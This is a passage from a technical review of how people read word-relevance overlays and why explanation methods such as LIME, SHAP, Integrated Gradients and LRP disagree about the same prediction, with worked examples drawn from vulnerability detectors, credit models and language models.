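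Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who rated words in sentences that a model was supposedly checking for factual accuracy. Word length, sentence length and position in the study again affected the ratings. So did capitalisation, a word's place in the sentence and its grammatical role.

The thresholds in this experiment were about 1.7 units apart on average, so some effects can be roughly converted into rating points. A word in capitals got about 1.1 points more than a lower-case word of the same colour, although this estimate is very uncertain. A capital first letter added about a quarter of a point. A number got about 0.8 points more than a punctuation mark of the same colour, and a time expression such as "today" got about one point more than the punctuation mark. If programmers react similarly, they will underrate coloured brackets and overrate coloured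 numbers.

A third experiment used Integrated Gradients from a real sentiment classifier. Its 60 participants each saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected colours. Word length and colour rank again had an effect with ordinary colours, as did word frequency.

### Bars and corrected colours

The bars were separate from the text and showed relevance by their height within a fixed frame, so a word's length did not affect the size of its bar. With bars, word length no longer had a detectable effect (p = 0.38, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of an effect). This supports the explanation that longer words look more relevant because their coloured area is larger. If participants had considered long words more meaningful, the effect should have persisted with bars.

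Bars also lowered the ratings by about 0.4 points overall. The rank of the bar, the equivalent of colour rank, still mattered. Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed frame to prevent this because it shows readers the zero and the maximum.

The corrected colours were meant to cancel the distortions in advance, using the statistical model from the first experiment:

1. Predict how important the word will seem at its current shade in its own sentence.
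2. Predict how important a word with the original shade would seem in a fixed reference context.
3. Lighten the word slightly if the first prediction is higher, and darken it slightly if it is lower.
4. Repeat this for every word many times, because each change affects the colour ranks of the other words.

In the phrase "many thanks 2scompany ...", the procedure lightened "thanks" and darkened the rest. Participants rated corrected overlays about 0.7 points higher than ordinary ones, and word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way. Position in the study had no significant effect with corrected colours, but it had none with ordinary colours in this experiment either (p = 0.26). This is therefore weak evidence that the correction removed a position effect, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success.

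The reference context may be part of the problem. It assumes a word of 24.6 characters, but Schuff and colleagues excluded words of 20 or more characters before fitting the model, so the procedure compared every word with a prediction for a length outside the data. Even a successful correction would have a disadvantage, because two words with the same relevance could appear in different shades.

### The colour of the word next to it

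In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues used the same task to test whether a word's colour changes the rating of the next word. They took 150 sentences from Wikipedia and told participants that a model was deciding whether each was factual. The analysis covers 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values from a real language model.

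They distinguished neighbouring words that form a phrase from those that don't. To count as a phrase, two words had to belong together grammatically and occur together unusually often, as in "ice hockey". "Has been" is a frequent pair but failed the grammatical test.

With random colours, Jacovi and colleagues found that a word to the left in the same phrase shifted the rating towards its own colour if the rated word had a medium shade. A dark "New" would make "York" seem more relevant, an effect psychologists call assimilation. Unrelated neighbours on either side shifted the rating away from their own colour, which psychologists call contrast. A dark "since" after "New York" would make "York" seem less relevant.

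With SHAP values, only the neighbour on the right within a phrase had a significant effect. It pulled the ratings of lightly coloured words towards its own colour and pushed those of medium-coloured words away. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related, whereas random values are not. The smaller number of participants may also have contributed. The experiments are good evidence that neighbouring words influence readers, but the direction of the influence is too inconsistent to use for correcting colours.

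Jacovi and colleagues also retested most of the earlier factors. The table shows which ones had a significant effect in the five experiments with ordinary colours. A dash means the experiment did not test the factor.

| Factor | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
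| Position in the study | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colour rank | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Capitalisation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Place in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sentiment | Yes | – | No | – | – |

In their text, Jacovi and colleagues report an effect of capitalisation with SHAP values too, but their detailed results give it a p-value of 0.71. Only word length mattered every time. With so many factors tested, effects that appear only once could be due to chance.

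### Do people find overlays helpful?

Readers may not like the display they read most accurately. For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by type of study, with help from a transformer. The software marked the words with the highest attention weights by background colour, text darkness or a horizontal bar under each word.

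The experts gave the marked words low ratings for helpfulness. For systematic reviews, the average was 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. The experts also reported more frustration with bars (49 out of 100) than with background colour (30) or no marking (28). They rated the model's predicted probability higher, above 4 on average. These comparisons are tentative because there were only five participants. The experts may have been right to find the markings unhelpful, because attention weights don't show how a word affected the prediction.

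In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people two kinds of explanation for why a system had classified product reviews as real or fake. One was an overlay that coloured the words using LRP, and the other gave written reasons, such as contradictions or repetitive praise. On a scale from −2 (overlay much better) to 2 (written reasons much better), the averages were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort. Some participants said the overlay did not tell them why the coloured words mattered.

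The preference is clear, but it doesn't show that the written reasons helped people understand the classifier. A language model wrote them after being told to judge the review itself and name cues that people associate with fakes. It was also given a further prompt to make the explanation "convincing, trustworthy". The language model did not work from the LRP values, and Naveed and colleagues did not test whether its reasons matched what the classifier had used. Participants may therefore have placed more trust in the explanation that described the classifier less accurately.

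### Overlays on source code

Source code adds another risk of misreading, because the analyst doesn't read the same text that the network receives. In the buffer overflow described earlier, VulDeePecker received both buffer sizes as INT0, so an analyst can attribute a correct relevance value to a number that never reached the network.

The placeholders are easy to lose track of. Warnecke and colleagues describe the mistake as reading INT0 and INT1 as buffer sizes of 50 and 100, but in this snippet INT1 always stands for the 1 in `100-1`.

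Coloured brackets and semicolons are hard to use for a different reason. The overlay looks the same whether the detector has learned to rely on them or the vector is wrong. If the detector does rely on them, the analyst has found a fault in the detector, though not the flaw in the program. Warnecke and colleagues think the detector is probably at fault, but an analyst who dismisses punctuation, like the participant who doubted the red full stop, would miss this.

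Two overlays of the same snippet show how an analyst's expectations can mislead in the other direction. Integrated Gradients highlights the call to `wmemset`, which fills the source buffer. LIME highlights the call to `memmove`, where the overflow happens, and marks `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer who knows about the overflow will probably find LIME's overlay more convincing. But the network may have flagged the snippet for some other reason, so the overlay shows only that LIME's values match the programmer's understanding of the flaw.

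Warnecke and colleagues made these observations while inspecting overlays themselves, and did not test other analysts. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested 30 programmers who used an AI code-completion tool. They worked faster and made more targeted changes when the tool highlighted the tokens they were most likely to edit. Highlighting the tokens that the model had considered least probable was no better than no highlighting. Relevance values measure neither the likelihood of an edit nor the probability of a token, so neither result applies to them directly.

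A suitable test for relevance overlays would measure whether they help programmers make correct decisions. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes such a task for written explanations, in which 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether reported vulnerabilities were real. Researchers could use the same task to compare overlays on source code with overlays on placeholders. They could also add randomly coloured overlays to see whether real relevance values improve programmers' decisions or only make them feel more confident.

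Schuff and colleagues and Jacovi and colleagues tested lay readers on ordinary sentences, so their experiments can't settle these questions. It remains to be tested whether programmers also overrate long names and underrate punctuation. Both teams also used shades of a single colour, so their results don't show how well people understand overlays with separate colours for positive and negative relevance. How readers treat uncoloured code needs testing too, since one participant in Vitale and colleagues' survey worried about overlooking what the overlay did not highlight.

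## How much do methods disagree about the same prediction?

In one example, Warnecke and colleagues show explanations of VulDeePecker's prediction for code that splits a string at an equals sign and then copies one of the pieces. The function call that splits the string uses two variables, `i` and `n`, which the network receives as VAR2 and VAR3. LRP gives both variables positive relevance, as evidence for the prediction, but LIME gives them negative relevance, as evidence against it. LEMNA's overlay colours so many tokens that none stands out.

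The methods also disagree about the buffer overflow described earlier, where Integrated Gradients highlights `wmemset` and LIME marks it as evidence against the detection. An analyst who saw only one of these overlays would have no reason to suspect that another method contradicts it.

Warnecke and colleagues also compared the methods over whole data sets, since two snippets could be exceptions. For each pair of methods, they measured the overlap of the top features, as they did for repeated runs of a single method. The top features differed considerably, and for VulDeePecker every method gave a different top 10. Some of this difference is random, because a black-box method's top 10 changes from run to run. But LRP and Integrated Gradients give the same values every time, so the difference between those two isn't random.

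### What practitioners call disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. These figures don't measure how often methods disagree, because the participants were reporting from memory and had their own ideas of what counts as disagreement.

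Krishna and colleagues asked 25 participants how they judge whether two explanations disagree. Twenty-one relied most on which features ranked highest, and usually looked at the top 5 to 10. Nineteen checked whether the signs matched, 18 compared the order of the top features, and 16 compared particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost nobody compared the relevance values themselves. Twenty-four thought that values from different methods aren't comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a total.

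One participant saw two explanations of a refused loan. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The participant would have trusted the model's prediction with the first explanation but not the second, so trust in the model could have depended on the choice of method.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The first four use only each method's top k features, ranked by absolute value. The other two can use any set of features the user cares about. The last column of the table gives each measure's value for the two-token detector with k = 2, comparing the gradient's relevance vector, (1, 3), with the one from Integrated Gradients, (−0.5, 1.5).

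| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement (top-k overlap) | Features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 2/2 = 1 |
| Rank agreement | Features at the same position in both lists, divided by k | 2/2 = 1 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign, divided by k | 1/2 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same position and the same sign, divided by k | 1/2 |
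| Rank correlation | How similar the two orders are overall, from −1 to 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 1/1 = 1 |

Both methods rank the second token above the first, so every measure that ignores signs gives a perfect score. But the methods disagree about whether the first token counts for or against "vulnerable", which may be what the analyst wants to know. With k = 1, even the sign agreement would be 1, because neither list would include the first token.

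Rank correlation here means Spearman's coefficient:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σ D_i² / (n·(n² − 1))

D_i is the difference between the two ranks of feature i, and n is the number of features. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

Rank agreement is much stricter. Suppose two methods rank the same ten features, but one swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. No feature is in the same position in both lists, so the rank agreement is 0. The rank correlation is still 0.94, because each feature has moved only one place. Two explanations can therefore have low rank agreement even though most readers would consider them nearly the same.

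### Defendants, loans, news and images

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For methods that use sampling, they increased the number of samples until the values barely changed, or used many more than is usually recommended. Random variation should therefore explain less of the disagreement than in the VulDeePecker comparison.

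One of their networks used only seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, had rated a defendant as high risk. Feature agreement for the top five was higher than most of the other measures, partly because two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. The agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. Rank correlation doesn't have this limit, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods it was negative for several defendants, which means that one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low.

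The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. We'd expect this if the methods worked correctly, because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. The methods also disagreed when explaining logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, though they disagreed at least as strongly when explaining the network.

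Rank agreement fell as k increased. For random rankings, its expected value is 1 divided by the number of features at every k, so the fall suggests that the methods agreed more about the first few positions than about later ones. This is mildly reassuring for people who read only the top of the list.

The methods agreed less on a second data set, which describes German loan applicants using 20 features, than they did on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features leave more ways to disagree. The rank agreement expected between random rankings supports this, since it falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20. Rank agreements are hard to compare between data sets with different numbers of features unless these chance levels are known.

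For text, Krishna and colleagues used a network that sorts news into four topics and treated each word as a feature. They compared each method's top 11 words (k = 11), a quarter of the average text length of 44 words. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so fewer than about one in ten of the top words had the same position in both lists. Random rankings of 44 words would reach only about 0.02.

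The same explanations look less contradictory by other measures. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. The gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with 25% expected by chance. The methods agreed a good deal about which words mattered, but very little about their exact order.

On images, agreement between methods ranged from near-perfect to none. For LIME and KernelSHAP, Krishna and colleagues divided each photo into regions using existing outlines of the objects. The two methods had a rank correlation of 0.90, a feature agreement of 0.95 and a sign agreement of 0.92. For the gradient-based methods, each pixel was a feature. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is what unrelated rankings would give, and the other pairs of gradient-based methods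 also disagreed strongly.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size may explain the contrast. It probably plays a part, since two methods can assign relevance to different pixels and still highlight the same object. But the comparison changes the methods as well as the feature size, and KernelSHAP and LIME are closely related. To separate the two effects, one could sum the pixel relevance values within each region and compare the gradient-based methods again.

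### A credit-risk model in 2026

The more recent audit *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) again shows how much the answer depends on the measure. Their model predicts whether a borrower will default. It uses a small neural network to merge the predictions of four sets of decision trees and another neural network. They explained the whole system with SHAP and LIME, using 17 features.

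SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features. Two random lists of 10 features out of 17 would share 5.9 on average, and about one random pair in 20 would share at least 8, so the overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than 8 out of 10 suggests. SHAP and LIME shared only one of their top three features. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP's list. SHAP's most important feature, the size of the loan relative to income, ranked third in LIME's.

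Pratama and Tseng also compared the order of the eight shared features with Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. It is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The reported τ of 0.43 means that the methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs formed by the eight features and disagreed on 8. Pratama and Tseng conclude that SHAP and LIME agree on which features matter but not on their order. Their evidence about order is weak, because with only eight features a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), so the result can't distinguish moderate agreement from none.

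When Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP to each of the five underlying models, the top 10 lists overlapped by 0.86 on average, with a mean τ of 0.78. Switching models thus changed the order of the features less than switching methods did. All five models had learned from the same data, which helps to explain their similarity.

These rankings are averages over many applicants (100 for SHAP and 50 for LIME), while the VulDeePecker overlays and the COMPAS results concern single predictions. Averaging can hide disagreements about individual applicants. If SHAP ranks income above age for one applicant and below it for the next, and LIME does the reverse, their average rankings can still match.

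### Language models

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) applies five methods to single predictions of DeBERTa-v3, a transformer that sorts summaries of medical articles into five categories. The methods are SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient times input, and attention weights multiplied by their gradients. The paper compares the 20 tokens with the largest magnitudes under each.

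Their measure was the Jaccard index J, which divides the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. It gives lower values than top-k overlap, because shared tokens count only once in the total while each list's other tokens all count. For two lists of equal length:

top-k overlap = 2J / (1 + J)

The average Jaccard index was 0.27, which corresponds to an overlap of about 0.43, so two methods typically shared fewer than half of their top tokens. The lowest index was 0.036, between LIME and occlusion, which is the value for two lists that contain 28 different tokens between them and share only one.

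Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that related methods agree more, with an average index of 0.31 for SHAP and LIME compared with 0.19 for SHAP and the attention-based method. But they used only five texts, one per category, and the index for SHAP and LIME alone ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 across them. The choice of text made more difference than the choice of methods, so another five texts could change the order of the pairs.

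They also conclude that agreement is higher in categories that the model classifies well. Agreement was highest (0.33) for a text about cancer, where all five methods picked the word "metastatic". It was lowest (0.17) for a text from the general conditions category, where the model recognises only 6% of cases. For that text, no word was picked by all five methods. The pattern is plausible, since every method is likely to find an obvious clue. However, with only one text per category, we can't tell whether the category or the particular text made the difference.

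Disagreements between methods can also be systematic. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on 20-token sequences with random labels. In one version, the sequences consisted only of full stops and commas. Nothing in such a sequence indicates its label, so an unbiased method should rank each position as the most relevant about equally often over many sequences.

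On ModernBERT, the gradient assigned much more relevance to the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients treated positions more evenly but assigned more relevance to full stops than to commas. Some of these patterns may come from the models, but the methods must contribute too, because different methods produced different patterns on the same model. The two methods' overlays on real text should therefore differ in consistent ways, even where the text gives no reason for it.

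Kamp and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which methods differed in how much they favoured nouns, articles or punctuation but often picked words from the same phrase. Token-level measures count this as disagreement. If one method highlights `memmove` and another highlights the bracket after it, their top-1 overlap is 0, although both tokens belong to the same call. Comparing words, phrases or statements would reveal this partial agreement.

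Not every recent measurement shows weak agreement. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method on a sentiment task, and reports rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. However, the features were 116 components of a language model's internal values rather than tokens. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, had separated out these components. The comparison also used only magnitudes, so disagreements about sign would not have lowered the correlations.

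### Code models

For current code models, direct comparisons between methods are harder to find. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* compares each method with the lines known to contain the flaw, instead of with the other methods. It scales the relevance of each line to between 0 and 1, and sets the correct value to 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other. The score is then

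Σ min(relevance, correct value) / Σ max(relevance, correct value)

with both sums taken over all the lines. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The table shows the averages for three transformers that look for vulnerable functions, trained and tested on the same collection of C and C++ code.

| Detector | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
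| CodeBERT | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| LineVul | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| CodeT5 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

If a security team wanted the detector that focuses most on the flawed lines, its choice would depend on the explanation method, even with the same detectors and code. Last-layer attention ranks CodeT5 first and CodeBERT last, while AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients give the exact reverse order. First-layer attention hardly distinguishes the three detectors.

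Every method gives only low scores, so the conclusion that most of these detectors' relevance falls on lines without the flaw doesn't depend on any one method. AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients have almost identical scores on two of the detectors, but they may not highlight the same lines, because two methods can get the same low score by highlighting different harmless lines.

### What people do about conflicting explanations

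Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed each of 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network. In 68% of their answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This isn't an estimate of how often methods disagree, because Krishna and colleagues picked the pairs to cover different levels of agreement. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, participants chose it 67% of the time, whereas they chose gradient times input only 7% of the time.

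Their reasons had little to do with the particular prediction. About a third preferred a method for its theory, its stability or its more recent publication, and 23% said they use LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Another 32% chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which is risky for anyone looking for faults in a model. If a detector relies on semicolons, an overlay that highlights them will look less plausible than one that highlights `memmove`, and an analyst who follows intuition will discard the accurate one.

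Krishna and colleagues then asked the participants about their own work. Fourteen had encountered disagreements there:

- Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one that was easiest to implement.
- Five had no way of resolving disagreements.
- Two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is to the model.

The first two groups make up the 86% that Krishna and colleagues describe as using arbitrary rules or not knowing what to do. That figure is based on 12 people, and some of their rules are less arbitrary than others, since a method's theory can be a sensible reason to prefer it. But two people who follow different rules can give different explanations for the same decision without either making a mistake.

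Another response is to combine the explanations. Pratama and Tseng's system rescaled the SHAP and LIME scores and averaged them, in the hope that each method's quirks would cancel out. After comparing the rankings, they concluded that averaging two conflicting orders does not produce a consensus. Averaging can also hide a disagreement about sign. For the detector, averaging (1, 3) and (−0.5, 1.5) gives (0.25, 2.25), so the first token appears to count slightly towards "vulnerable", even though the second method gave it a negative score. The averaged scores match neither method's answer, and their total of 2.5 has no meaning for either.

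Pratama and Tseng suggest combining the lists of top features instead, for example by keeping only features that appear in both. This avoids inventing an order that neither method supports, but it doesn't resolve conflicts over signs, because both lists include the detector's two tokens. An overlay could at least warn the analyst by marking such tokens as disputed.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training the model. This could help someone building a new detector avoid conflicting overlays. It can't settle a conflict about a detector already in use, because retraining produces a different network. Agreement in the new network also wouldn't independently confirm that the explanations are right, because the training rewarded agreement.

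## Why do methods give the same feature different relevance?

The first token of the two-token detector has received values from −2 to 1, although neither the detector nor the snippet changed. The variation comes from choices that people make when they pick a method and its settings. Sarpong and Commey build their taxonomy around five of these choices, which they call the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. In plainer terms, a method may need:

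- a meaning for "absent"
- an input to compare with
- a route between the two inputs
- a set of altered inputs that count as nearby
- a rule for passing relevance back through the network

Their reporting checklist adds two choices that come before any method, the target score and the size of the features. Changing any one of these choices can change the result for the snippet (1, 1):

| Choice | Question | Values for the first token |
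|---|---|---|
| Target score | Which output do we explain? | 1 for the raw score, 0.20 for the probability (gradient) |
| Feature unit | What gets its own value? | −0.5 as a single token, 1 for both tokens as one feature (Shapley values) |
| Baseline | What do we compare the snippet with? | −0.5, 0 or 1 (Integrated Gradients) |
| Absent feature | What stands in for a missing token? | −0.25 or 0.25 (Shapley values) |
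| Path | By what route do we get from the baseline to the snippet? | −2, −0.5 or 1 |
| Neighbourhood | How much does each altered snippet count? | −0.5 to 1 (LIME) |
| Redistribution rule | How does each unit divide its relevance? | −0.5, 0.5 or 1 (LRP) |

### The baseline

With Integrated Gradients, we can change the baseline and keep everything else the same:

| Baseline | What we compare the snippet with | x1 | x2 | Sum |
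|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | An empty snippet | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | The snippet without its second token | 0 | 3 | 1 − (−2) = 3 |
| (0, 1) | The snippet without its first token | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

From (1, 0), the first token doesn't change along the line, so it gets zero and the second token gets the whole rise from −2 to 1. From (0, 1), the switch is on along the whole line, so the first token's slope is 3 − 2 = 1. Each row is correct for its own comparison. An analyst who wants to know whether the score would fall without the first token needs the last row.

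A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero relevance. This makes a black image a poor baseline if dark areas matter, because black pixels get none. An alternative is to average the results over many baselines. If we give equal weight to all four possible snippets, the detector's relevance values are (0.125, 1.125). Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of baseline, but 0.125 isn't the result of any of the three comparisons in the table.

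When two methods make different choices, their disagreement can still reveal something about the model. Sarpong and Commey go too far in arguing that it "reflects the choices, not the model". For example, the baselines (0, 0) and (0, 1) both lack the first token and differ only in the second. If the detector simply added up one term per token, the first token would get the same value from both baselines. Instead, it gets −0.5 from one and 1 from the other. Neither value is wrong, and they differ because the detector's response to one token depends on the other.

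### What stands in for an absent feature

A method can replace absent tokens independently of the tokens that remain, or conditionally, so that the replacements fit them. When tokens tend to occur together, this choice can determine whether a token the network ignores gets any relevance.

Suppose a detector's score is 4·x1, so it never uses the second token. Each token occurs in half of the background snippets, and the snippet we want to explain contains both. The average background score is 2, which leaves 2 points to divide. The Shapley values are:

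| Share of snippets with the second token that also contain the first | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 80% | (2, 0) | (1.4, 0.6) |
| 100% | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the last row, the second token appears only when the first does, so knowing only that the second is present raises the expected score from 2 to 4. Conditional replacement therefore assigns relevance to the second token, but independent replacement assigns it none because changing that token never changes the score.

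Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over whether independent or conditional replacement is better. Janzing and colleagues recommend independent replacement for almost all purposes, because conditional replacement treats association as causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional replacement for risk management, because independent replacement tests a model on combinations that never occur. Independent replacement is better for finding faults in the detector in this example, because conditional replacement gives a value of 1 to a token the detector ignores, and that value describes the data rather than the detector. But independent replacement can create code with an opening bracket and no closing one, and the network's score for such code may mean little.

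Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, separate the effect of related features from the effect of interactions. One of their examples is the model

f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4

in which X2 and X3 are either 1 or −1, and X4 tends to be close to X3. Suppose all four features are 1. With independent replacement, X4 gets 2. With conditional replacement it gets about 2.76, because an X4 of 1 makes it likely that X3 is also 1. The value of X1 depends on how a method treats the product 3·X1·X2. It is 0 if the method ignores the interaction, 1.5 if the method splits it equally, and 3 if X1 gets all of it.

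Some methods measure relevance by removing features. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two of these methods replace the removed features in the same way, any difference between their results comes entirely from interactions. If the two methods treat interactions in the same way, the difference comes from the relations between features. These results apply only to methods that remove features, so they don't explain why a gradient differs from a Shapley value.

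One remedy is to divide the inputs into regions with few interactions and explain each region separately. The two-token detector needs two regions. Its score is x1 in snippets with the second token and −2·x1 in snippets without it. The first token therefore contributes 1 in one region and −2 in the other, and the methods no longer disagree about its relevance within either region. A network that combines many of its 50 tokens could need far too many regions for anyone to read.

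The size and shape of the features also matter. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) used occlusion to explain a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images, varying only the patches and what replaced them. The patches were squares or irregular regions of different sizes, and the replacements included the lowest possible value, a class average and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. Some of the resulting relevance maps contradicted each other. Replacement values are a particular problem in radar images because calm water looks dark, so filling a patch with the lowest value may make it look flooded. The name "occlusion", like "LRP", therefore doesn't fully specify a method.

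### One output or the difference between two

The target score can be a single output or the difference between two outputs. Explaining the difference answers why the network preferred one answer to another. For raw scores z1 and z2, the softmax gives

z1 − z2 = ln(p1 / p2)

so a token that raises both scores by 2 gets no relevance, because it leaves the odds unchanged. With gradients and AttnLRP, the relevance vector for the difference is simply the vector for one output minus the vector for the other.

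Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to investigate mistakes by language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each mistake, they located the first wrong token and looked for an alternative that would have led towards the correct answer. They then used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' raw scores. They required a difference of more than 1, so the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

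Only a minority of the mistakes could be explained this way. In tasks where the model acts as an agent, 17% of mistakes had a suitable pair of tokens, compared with 20% in coding, 21% in instruction following and 41% in mathematics. For instruction-following and agent tasks, the usual obstacle was that no single replacement token led to a correct answer.

Except in mathematics, the overlay alone was usually enough to suggest a cause for the remaining mistakes. The most common cause was too little relevance on an important part of the prompt. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without any commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, but its relevance wasn't negative, whereas in a larger model it clearly was. When a model calculating 1.0175^20 continued "1.4" with 0 instead of 1, neither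 the overlay nor a map of relevance between the layers explained why. The error lies in the calculation, so there was no word in the prompt that could have been given too little relevance.

These explanations depend on human judgement. Two annotators read each overlay and decided whether it revealed the cause. At first they agreed on only 71% of the instruction cases and 47% of the coding cases. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88% of a set of coding cases. They also knew the right token, which makes it easier to find a plausible explanation in the colours.

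Tan and colleagues also found that relevance across the prompt became negative when a larger model corrected a mistake, and they take this as evidence that the larger model improved for the right reasons. But relevance values roughly add up to the wrong token's score minus the right token's score. That difference is negative once a model prefers the right token, so the relevance values have to be mostly negative. The change in the instruction part of the prompt is more informative, because the total doesn't determine where the negative relevance falls.

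The explanation may also change with the alternative token. In 12 cases, Tan and colleagues tried three other pairs of tokens, and on average 7.5 of the 10 tokens with the highest positive relevance stayed the same. This suggests that the evidence for the wrong token is fairly stable, but it doesn't show whether the evidence against it, such as the word "commas", is equally stable.

### A model without interactions

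*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, by Koenen and Wright (2024), attributes most disagreement to the fact that methods measure different things. Koenen and Wright divide the methods into four groups:

- **Prediction-sensitive methods**, such as gradients and SmoothGrad, measure sensitivity.
- **Fixed-reference methods**, such as gradient times input and LRP, measure contribution from a baseline that the user doesn't choose, usually zero.
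- **Reference-based methods**, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, measure contribution from a baseline that the user chooses.
- **Shapley-based methods** for neural networks average the results of reference-based methods over many baselines from the data.

They illustrate the groups with simulated data:

Y = X1 + X2 + X3² + X4 + noise

X1 has an average of 0 and X2 an average of 2. X3 is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 2, and X4 is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. They trained a network on 2,000 such examples. To see the differences exactly, we can use a model that has learned the formula perfectly. For the input (0.5, 1.5, 1, 1), it predicts 4, and the relevance values are:

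| Method | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, average baseline | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Shapley-based, baselines from the data | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The top-ranked feature depends on the method. It is X2 with a zero baseline, X4 with the Shapley-based method, and X3 with the other three. The Shapley-based method gives X3 zero relevance because X3² is 1 here, which is also its average in the data. The methods disagree strongly even though the model has no interactions, the features are unrelated, and none of the values depends on random sampling.

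In further simulations with 12 features, Koenen and Wright tested whether the methods agree apart from such shifts by comparing each feature's relevance with its true effect across 1,000 inputs. When they centred the data on zero or used average values as the baseline, reference-based and Shapley-based methods followed the true effects closely, but gradients did not. Gradient times input and LRP did well for linear effects but worse for nonlinear ones. Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines".

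The result holds for these simulations, but their design favours it. In a model that adds up separate terms, changing the baseline shifts a feature's relevance by the same amount for every input. Such a constant shift doesn't affect correlation, but it can change both the ranking of features and the signs of their relevance in a single prediction.

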